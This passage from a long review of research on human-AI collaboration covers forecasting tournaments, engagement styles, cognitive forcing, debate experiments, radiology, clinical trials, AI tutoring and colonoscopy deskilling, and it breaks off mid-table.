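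Policymakers often want conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier, and it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to believed that AI was improving but still behind top superforecasters, and they expected a new benchmark within months. Until then, the only evidence that people are better at conditional forecasts is an old test and expert opinion.

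Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. A party may be more likely to win an election during a recession, so its victory can predict a weak economy without causing one. To separate causation from correlation, a forecaster has to consider many combinations of circumstances, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 of them. Working through them all would exhaust a person but is easy for an AI, so this may turn out to be a strength of machines. The institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

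Alexander's agenda also includes forecasting AI progress, which both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Combining the human and AI forecasts wouldn't have helped, because both were wrong in the same direction.

Questions about the distant future are hard for a different reason, because nobody can score the answers in time to learn whom to trust. Alexander, who supports a US-China treaty to slow down AI, asked the same AI systems how likely one was, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He remained hopeful, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves, but admitted that this was "a bad look". A record of short-term forecasts can't show whether he found a real exception, like Meehl's broken leg, or rejected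 good advice because he disliked it.

Someone must also decide how to act on a forecast. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to a decision-maker, who needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. AI can help answer those questions too, and quickly. One of Alexander's forecasts took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the decision also depends on the decision-maker's goals and how much risk they will accept.

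Harford makes a different case for human forecasting, which holds even if people don't improve the AI's forecast. He compares forecasting to writing an essay, because someone who has an AI write the essay misses the thinking that drafting involves. Planning for possible futures also brings experts and decision-makers together to think about them in a structured way. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. These benefits go to the participants, so an organisation could have them while using the AI's forecast for the decision.

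### The case for leaving people out

People may soon be unable to improve the accuracy of AI forecasts. Bots have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, and Alexander calculated in July that at this rate they would be well ahead of the best human forecasters within a year. A person who adjusted the AI's forecast would then usually make it less accurate. This is the forecasting version of the upper capability threshold in the MIT model.

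Suppose the AI's Brier score improves to 0.080 while the professional's stays at 0.097. By the formula for averaging, a simple average would beat the AI only if the two forecasts typically differed by more than 18 percentage points. A smaller weight on the person could help if they differed by more than 13 points, but below that, any fixed weight on the person would make the result worse. At 15 points, the best weight would be 12%. An algorithm could estimate that weight from past results, but a person editing the AI's forecasts by hand would have to make equally small changes.

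People would also have to compete with other models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats what the group already knows. That is a good reason to include a person, but it applies equally to an AI model whose errors are unusual, and such a model could answer thousands of questions a day.

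Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict such events, and that people are already near the limit. If they are right, the AI's lead will stay small, and people could keep adding something as long as they still disagree with the AI. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work and says it hasn't found language models equal to its superforecasters, though it admits its sample is small.

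The tournament results don't yet support one prediction over the other, since both allow for a tie in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which should give ForecastBench a current human score. If the institute also published a score for forecasts that combine the superforecasters' predictions with those of the best AI systems, we could see whether people still improve the forecast.

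## How people engage with AI, and whether engagement is the bottleneck

Forecasting tournaments score people and AI separately, but most people who use AI to make a forecast will talk to it before settling on an answer. Two people with the same model can get very different results if one copies its first answer and the other asks what would make that answer wrong. Some researchers believe engagement now limits what people and AI achieve together. Engagement here means the effort people put into forming their own view, testing the AI's answer and reconciling the two.

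If engagement is the bottleneck, then once an AI is good enough, joint performance depends more on what people do with it than on which model they use. Results should then vary more among people who use the same model than among models that similar people use. Even if they do, making people engage more might not improve their results, because the people who do well with AI may know more or reason better. To find out, researchers have to change how people engage and measure whether their results improve.

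### Three styles of forecasting with AI

The main study behind the claim is *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, a pilot that Vivienne Ming published in July 2026. Ming recruited 78 people in Berkeley, California, and formed 26 teams of three. Fourteen teams had access to one of four language models, and the other 12 worked without AI. The study used 30 questions on economics, business and international relations from the real-money prediction market Polymarket, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team considered ten of these questions, drawn at random, and each member entered their own probabilities. Each model also forecast all 30 on its own.

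Afterwards, Ming sorted the 42 people who worked with AI into three styles. "Automators" took the model's answer and added little reasoning. "Validators" already had a guess and used the model to check it. "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with the model, exploring what might make a forecast wrong and using the model to stay close to the data. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

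| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) alone | – | 0.071 |
| Qwen3 (8B) alone | – | 0.055 |
| GPT-4o alone | – | 0.046 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | – | 0.046 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

If we take these figures at face value, style mattered a lot. The gap between Cyborgs and Validators is about eleven times the gap between the best and worst models. Cyborgs beat every model, and Validators did worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, which would score 0.25.

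The result looks much weaker without the sorting. The average score of all 42 people with AI was about 0.136, compared with 0.147 for people without AI and 0.055 for the models alone (lower is better). Access to a model barely helped, and people would have done far better by copying its answers. These averages are compatible with the engagement claim, but they don't show which way of using the model is best.

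Sorting people into styles afterwards makes cause and effect hard to separate, since someone who reasons well will also leave a record that looks like good reasoning with an AI. Ming doesn't report whether the person who assigned the styles knew the scores. The "automator" label also fits the scores poorly, because automators supposedly took the model's answer, yet they did worse than the weakest model did alone.

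Style was also closely tied to personality. Cyborgs scored about four standard deviations higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility and curiosity, so the two groups hardly overlapped, and no analysis could separate the effect of style from that of the traits. The same traits predicted accuracy even better among people who had no AI. The correlation with error was −0.66 without AI and −0.25 with it for humility, and about −0.45 and −0.32 for perspective-taking. These may be the traits of a good forecaster. The best evidence that working with AI is a separate skill is that general cognitive ability predicted accuracy without AI (about −0.45) but not with it (−0.10).

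The sample is effectively even smaller, because the analysis treats teammates as independent even though they shared a model and a set of questions. The nine Cyborgs could have come from as few as three teams, which might have drawn easy questions. Ming's notes describe them as exploring what the market might be missing, so they may also have known the market price. Anyone who copied that price would have scored about 0.035.

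The scores also look odd. Ming's confidence interval implies that the scores of the 35 people without AI had a standard deviation of only about 0.009. Luck alone should produce a much wider spread. Suppose a forecaster always says 80% or 20% and leans the right way on 24 of the 30 questions. Their average score across all 30 is 0.16, but their score on the ten questions they drew would typically be about 0.06 higher or lower. Ming also excluded one person for a negative Brier score, which is mathematically impossible. Someone should check the data before anyone relies on these figures.

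The study doesn't test the other half of its title, about model benchmarks. Ming reports how each model did alone but not how people did with each model, and 14 teams spread over four models would be too few for that comparison. The title relies on an analogy between a person's cognitive ability and a model's benchmark score. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger replication that will assign people to styles where possible.

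### Do people differ more than models?

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) offers a better test, because it assigned hundreds of people at random to a strong or a weak model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann analysed the answers of 667 of its participants. GPT-4o alone scored 32 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8B alone, but people with GPT-4o scored only about six points higher than people with Llama. *ChatBench* itself reported a gap of 25 points when the models worked alone and could answer in their own words. The gap fell to 9 points when people went straight to the AI, and to 5 when they answered on their own first.

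Some of this narrowing would happen however people used the AI. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, so the model could only help with the other 44.5%. If people always recognised the right answer when they or the model had it, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, a gap of 32 points would shrink to 14.

For these two models and these multiple-choice questions, differences between people mattered more than the difference between the models. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that if the average person with AI gets a question right 75% of the time, someone one standard deviation better would get it right about 87% of the time, and someone one standard deviation worse about 58%.

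People's ability to answer questions with AI was also partly separate from their ability to answer them alone. The correlation between the two was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to measure. To look for an explanation, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how far each prompt took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not clearly better without it. The link is weak. The ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with ability with AI, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. The link may also reflect good prompt-writing, because a clear prompt gets a better response whatever its author was thinking.

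Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the person ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Often the person had asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a figure needed for a mathematics problem.

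*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an even larger loss. Three models tested alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios. Members of the public who used those models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. The paper identifies the interaction between user and model as the problem.

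These results support the idea that people limit the outcome, but not necessarily through lack of effort. Checking an answer more carefully does little for someone who never received the right one. That person needs to ask a better question or use a model that detects what is missing, which newer models may do better than GPT-4o did.

People also corrected some of the AI's mistakes by talking to it. When they correctly answered a question that the AI almost always got wrong alone, the AI had given the right answer in 49% of the conversations with GPT-4o and 43% of those with Llama. People can't correct the AI this way when they see its advice but can't question it, as in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed that experiment and found that on every question the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have done alone.

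### Answering before the AI does

One way to make people think is to have them answer before they see any advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as a form of cognitive forcing, a technique that Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021. Their experiment also let some people decide whether to see the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, reports that such techniques reduced automatic acceptance of advice more reliably than explanations did.

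Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. The techniques were least effective for people with a low "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians judged whether patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery, and could answer before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, answers first given before it ended up right about as often as those first given after it (30 of 58 versus 6 of 12). Committing first can look more protective than it is if we count only clinicians who had already answered correctly, who kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases. The numbers are small, and clinicians chose when to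 answer, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from answering first.

Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn, which may be why clinicians in four of the seven clinical datasets rejected most of the useful corrections from a better AI. Conversation may make people more willing to change their minds. In ChatBench, people who answered first and then talked to the AI corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

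The most promising approach varies the help from case to case. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. For each question, a program decided whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request or give no help. It had learned from data on 142 earlier participants which kind of help worked best, depending on how certain the AI was, what the person seemed to know and how much they enjoyed thinking.

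In both experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this program produced more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. It also led to complementarity, though in a different group each time. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking scored 75%, compared with 59% alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people who enjoyed thinking less scored 77%, compared with 73% for the AI. People in the second experiment whose kind of help was chosen at random did significantly worse, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. The choice of help had no significant effect on how much people enjoyed the task.

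In the data, people who enjoyed thinking were more than twice as likely to ask for advice as people who didn't. Offering advice only on request may therefore leave many people without advice that would help them.

The second experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of measuring engagement by assuming that people who follow wrong advice haven't thought about it. Among people who enjoyed thinking less, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they also made more mistakes by following the AI. A person can think hard about a misleading explanation and find it convincing. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that overreliance doesn't necessarily mean a lack of engagement.

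### AI that asks questions or argues both sides

An AI can also withhold its conclusion and let the person reach their own. Ming tested this with a separate group of 30 people, who used a "Socratic" version of a weak model that prompted them to reason and never gave an answer. Cyborgs made up 30% of this group, compared with 21% in the main study, but each figure represents nine people, so the difference could easily be chance. People who would have copied an answer lost the benefit of doing so, and their Brier score was 0.149, about the same as for people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at 1 to 2 out of 10.

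*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an AI that helped people weigh hypotheses with one that recommended an answer. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with help weighing hypotheses and 28.9 with a recommendation, but their Brier scores did not differ significantly. Only the recommendations made people more inclined to give a positive answer. The extra 20 seconds may therefore have preserved people's own standards without making their judgments more accurate.

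The wording of a prompt can also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. They missed errors least often when they examined the plan's assumptions and most often when they considered "what if" questions. Examining assumptions directs attention to where a plan may be wrong, while imagining alternatives may draw attention away. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI lowered people's trust in it but had no significant effect on how accurate they thought it was.

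#### What people changed after a debate

An AI can present the arguments for both answers instead of asking questions. In their October 2026 debate study, Carro and colleagues also recorded how people revised their judgments. One group read a debate. Another talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in about half of the conversations and the wrong one in the rest.

| | Read a debate | Questioned one adviser |
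|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41% | 51% |
| Right after | 58% | 49% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

People who talked to a single adviser changed their minds more often than people who read a debate (34 of 80, compared with 23 of 92), but about as often for the worse as for the better. They also gained more confidence, though they were no more accurate. The debate group started with more mistakes to correct, and the difference in final scores could be due to chance, but its revisions were much better on balance.

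This result doesn't fit well with the engagement claim. People with a single adviser could ask questions and get replies, while people in the debate group only read. The debate group still did better, probably because the debates always included the case for the right answer. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help either. When 127 people discussed a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Another 105 people discussed it with two AI models, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could also be due to chance.

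The debates don't show complementarity. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate without reading any debate, so most people would have done better to ask it for the answer, if they could know it was reliable.

### Paying people to be right

If people accept bad advice because checking it takes too much effort, paying them for accuracy should help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this with questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that their AI almost always got wrong. In three experiments with about 2,500 people in total, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost.

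Having money at stake made people with AI advice slightly more accurate. Their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in the third. In the two experiments where people had to request the advice, those with money at stake requested it less often, but still for at least 4.5 of the six questions on average. People without AI were right on 27% to 33% of questions in those two experiments, so payment recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

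The advice also made people less willing to admit ignorance. Across Marcoccia and colleagues' five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, compared with only 1% to 8% for people with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without payment was 30 among people without AI and 76 among people with it.

These experiments measure how well people resist bad advice, but they can't show whether payment improves judgment in general. When the AI is nearly always wrong, anything that makes people use it less will raise their accuracy, but the same change would lower their accuracy if the AI were good.

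In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI, and the researchers varied whether it was right. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical use of AI "cognitive surrender". At those rates, access to the AI still improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about three-eighths of the time, so surrendering to a good AI may be sensible for someone who only wants the answer.

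Paying people and giving them immediate feedback made them "far more likely to question and override incorrect AI advice", according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). People still sometimes followed incorrect advice, and because they received payment and feedback together, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Shaw and Nave also found that people with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, surrendered to AI more. In the Berkeley study, fluid intelligence did not predict accuracy among people who had AI.

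### Other explanations for the shortfall

Better advice can improve results even if people's habits stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people answered questions alone and then again with AI advice. Four of the five AIs were each right 66% of the time, but they differed in how well their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People were right about 55% of the time before the advice. Afterwards, their accuracy ranged from 67% with the AI whose confidence was least informative to 78% with the most informative, though nobody had asked them to think harder. Even a careful person can gain little from an adviser that is uninformative or that repeats what the person already knows. Such repetition is the problem behind correlation neglect.

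Another possible bottleneck is a lack of feedback, since even people who try hard may not know when to trust an AI if they never learn the right answers.

Some apparent engagement may also be knowledge of the subject. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, the tutors who saw its answer were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%. The tutors may have thought harder, but they also knew more about tutoring.

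With a strong AI, extra effort may even do harm, because people find more reasons to reject good advice. In the dominance trap, by contrast, people stop correcting a strong AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that people who cared how their use of AI would look to others rejected its advice more often. They replaced advice they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Each extra ten seconds spent on the initial answer was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in accuracy.

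### An experiment that could tell them apart

These explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers made people think harder while keeping the AI the same.

| What limits the result | Effect of making people think harder | What should help more |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Joint accuracy rises | Nothing else is needed |
| No new information | Decisions take longer but are no better | Giving one side evidence the other lacks |
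| No feedback | Little gain at first | Telling people the answers, with gains that grow over time |
| AI too strong | People reject more right advice than wrong | Letting the AI decide |

A good experiment would randomly assign people to a weak or a strong model, and either to ordinary use or to a routine in which they form a view, look for the best counterargument and explain their final answer. It could also vary whether people have evidence that the AI lacks and whether they learn the outcomes. If engagement is the bottleneck, the routine should improve results more than the stronger model does, even without new evidence or feedback. If the routine helps only people with private evidence, the bottleneck was information. How often people reject wrong advice would be a poor measure of the routine, because making people suspicious of all advice would raise that number too.

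Researchers would also have to avoid changing engagement by measuring it. The simplest way to count reliance patterns is to record a person's own answer before they see the AI's, but this makes the person commit to an answer first. ChatBench avoided this by letting some people go straight to the AI and using other people's answers to estimate how the first group would have done alone.

For forecasting, Ming's planned replication could become this experiment if it also assigned the models at random and reported people's scores for each model. Everyone should answer the same questions at the same time, without seeing the market price. Participants should also rate how much they liked the routine, since people who rate a tool 1 or 2 out of 10 are unlikely to keep using it afterward.

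## AI assistance in workplaces, clinics and schools

Many of the experiments described so far were short, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. People who use AI at work usually know their subject, often have information that the AI lacks, and may use the same system for years. They might learn from it or lose skills they no longer practise.

### Demand forecasts for 1,888 products

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment at a consumer goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. A machine-learning system forecast weekly demand for 1,888 products in six steps, which included weighing the company's own forecast against the retailer's. The researchers randomly decided how much the company's 15 professional forecasters could adjust the process for each product: not at all for 873 products,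 in the two main steps for 746, and in all six for 269. The forecasters could ask colleagues about recent changes in marketing or production that the system might have missed.

The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand. New products are those launched within the previous six months.

| Forecast | AI alone | People adjust two steps | People adjust all six |
|---|---|---|---|
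| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |

Letting people adjust all six steps halved the error on 13-week forecasts for established products, but more than doubled the error for new products. On two-week forecasts for established products, adjusting two steps worked best, and adjusting all six made no significant difference.

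Revilla and colleagues attribute this to the amount of sales history available. Someone with years of sales figures can recognise an unusual change and correct for it, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. With only a few weeks of figures, people tend to see trends in random variation. This explanation is plausible, but one might have expected the opposite, since outside knowledge should be most valuable where the system has the least data.

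The harm to new products is also less certain than it appears in the table. If new products were spread evenly across the three groups, forecasters fully adjusted only about 70 of them. All the results come from the last week of the experiment, in April 2020, when the pandemic may have made demand unusual. The 13-week measure, as the paper describes it, could also be forecast demand divided by actual demand, which would make 100% a perfect score. On that reading, full adjustment is still best for established products and worst for new ones, but the AI alone is almost exactly right for new ones.

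Nobody made forecasts without the system, so the experiment can't establish augmentation or complementarity. It does show that people improved on the AI for established products, which is one of the two comparisons complementarity requires. This may be the more useful comparison for a company that already has such a system, because it shows which forecasts are worth the forecasters' time.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

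*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured human and AI accuracy separately and together. The researchers paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

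The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists could still add something, because seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. Using a formula to combine their probabilities with the AI's raised the score from 0.85 for the AI alone to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were no more accurate on average than those who didn't. The experiment therefore shows neither augmentation nor complementarity, even though both were possible.

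Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions 18% closer to the AI's. This helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Kovach and colleagues analyzed this experiment and found evidence of correlation neglect and too little weight on the AI. Both faults also appear in Agarwal and colleagues' own best-fitting model, in which radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (0.26) and their own evidence nearly full weight (0.88). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken by itself, multiplies the odds by four. The right answer is 50% if the prediction is based on new evidence, but still 20% if it is based only on what the radiologist already saw. The radiologist in this model says 30%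 in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

Given these habits, it may be better to divide cases between AI and radiologists than to have them work on each case together. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For one common abnormality, the best policy gave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. Even when the calculation assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely costly, radiologists read only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the policy would have given many more cases to a radiologist with AI. A newer model that also read the clinical history might leave fewer cases for radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Eric Topol and Pranav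 Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, have since called for AI and radiologists to have clearly separate roles.

Some radiologists did become more accurate with AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment using a wider set of 15 findings, on which average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. A typical difference between radiologists in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in gain, which is small but as large as the average gain. The link with confidence was weaker in some parts of the data, and neither link shows that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help.

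#### Two years of use in hospitals

Radiologists may also accept more of an AI's advice as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change.

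The rising agreement could mean that radiologists learned how good the AI was, or that they became too busy to question it. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, both a radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some clots. The data show that radiologists' reliance on the AI changed, but not whether they became more accurate.

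### Doctors with language models

A language model can discuss a whole case, including the patient's history, so it might be easier to work with than a list of probabilities. The first trials were not encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes one in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

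Later trials have found larger gains. In one trial of 92 physicians, summarised in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised patient-management scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. A 2026 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, found that doctors diagnosed better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) points out that neither trial showed that doctors with AI outperformed the AI alone. Both are therefore evidence of augmentation but not of complementarity.

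Two other 2026 studies tested people with and without AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those of an AI that cites medical sources. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases, some with ChatGPT-4o and some without. The table compares these studies with the first GPT-4 trial. The AI's score on the skin questions is calculated from the published counts.

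| Task | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis, physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% | Neither |
| Skin disease, physicians | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | Augmentation |
| Rheumatology, students | 32.4% | 77.5% | Lower than 77.5% | Complementarity |

The rheumatology result is striking because the students were much weaker than the model and still improved on it. They could also consult other resources, which may have helped them check its suggestions. But with only three cases, a single diagnosis the model tends to miss could decide the comparison.

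The skin disease study shows in more detail why complementarity is hard to reach. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, a net gain of 87. But they kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where the AI was right, and kept a right answer in only 31 where the AI was wrong. To beat the AI, they needed to be right in more of these disagreements than they were wrong.

The AI's citations both helped and misled physicians. When physicians thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, they accepted 77% of its useful corrections, compared with 34% when they saw no support. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, so part of this pattern may be due to physicians who already found the answer convincing being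 quicker to see support for it.

#### Trials with patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with 9,691 patients in Kenya rather than on written cases, which leave out most of what happens in a clinic. The 103 clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the model, which checked their notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes.

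Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the records of officers who had the model. This shows augmentation in the quality of recorded care, but there is no proof yet that patients recovered more often. The trial had no group treated by the AI alone.

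Under-reliance may explain part of the shortfall. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and considered 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice of how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of the cases.

Screening has produced clearer benefits. Sánchez describes a Swedish mammography trial of 105,934 women, in which readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with the standard method of two readers. The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%, and no more cancers than usual appeared between screening rounds. This is strong evidence of augmentation in routine care. The trial does not show whether the AI alone could have done as well, or whether fewer women will die.

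### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

The rheumatology students' higher scores with ChatGPT-4o don't show whether they would diagnose the next patient any better without it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, looked for such a lasting gain among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice sessions, one group used a plain GPT-4 chatbot that would answer any question, a second used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third practised without AI. All three groups then took a test on the same topic without AI.

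KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results for both stages. The last two columns turn the percentages into scores for an imaginary class whose unaided students solve 30 of 100 practice problems and score 50 on the test.

| Group | Practice, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 30 | 50 |
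| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse | 44 | 41.5 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% better | About the same | 68 | 50 |

The plain chatbot hurt students' test performance, and the one that gave hints made no difference to it despite a huge improvement in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both were excellent. Students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Hamsa Bastani also uses that word in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, where she worries that people who lean on AI won't build the skills they need to use it well.

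The students probably still learned something from their practice sessions, but less than they would have by working alone. The result doesn't mean that they forgot mathematics they already knew. Detecting the shortfall required a group without AI, because a comparison of each student's scores before and after practice might have shown an improvement in all three groups.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't repeat the experiment. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. FutureEd adds that the paper doesn't settle how many students do this or how much it harms their learning. The Turkish chatbots ran on GPT-4, and a current model might be a better tutor but would also give students better answers to copy.

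### Colonoscopy after AI arrived

Experienced doctors could lose skills by relying on AI, just as students may fail to acquire them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor works. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors found adenomas, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 54.8% of patients when they used such a system and 40.4% when they didn't.

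A 2025 study in Poland looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI assistance, before and after their clinics began using it. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the AI caused this drop, doctors who had worked with it were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

The study can't establish that. The doctors saw different patients in the two periods, and some of the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Workloads or staff may have changed too. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, which would have shown how far detection fell for other reasons. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

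A Norwegian trial has since provided one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
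|---|---|---|---|
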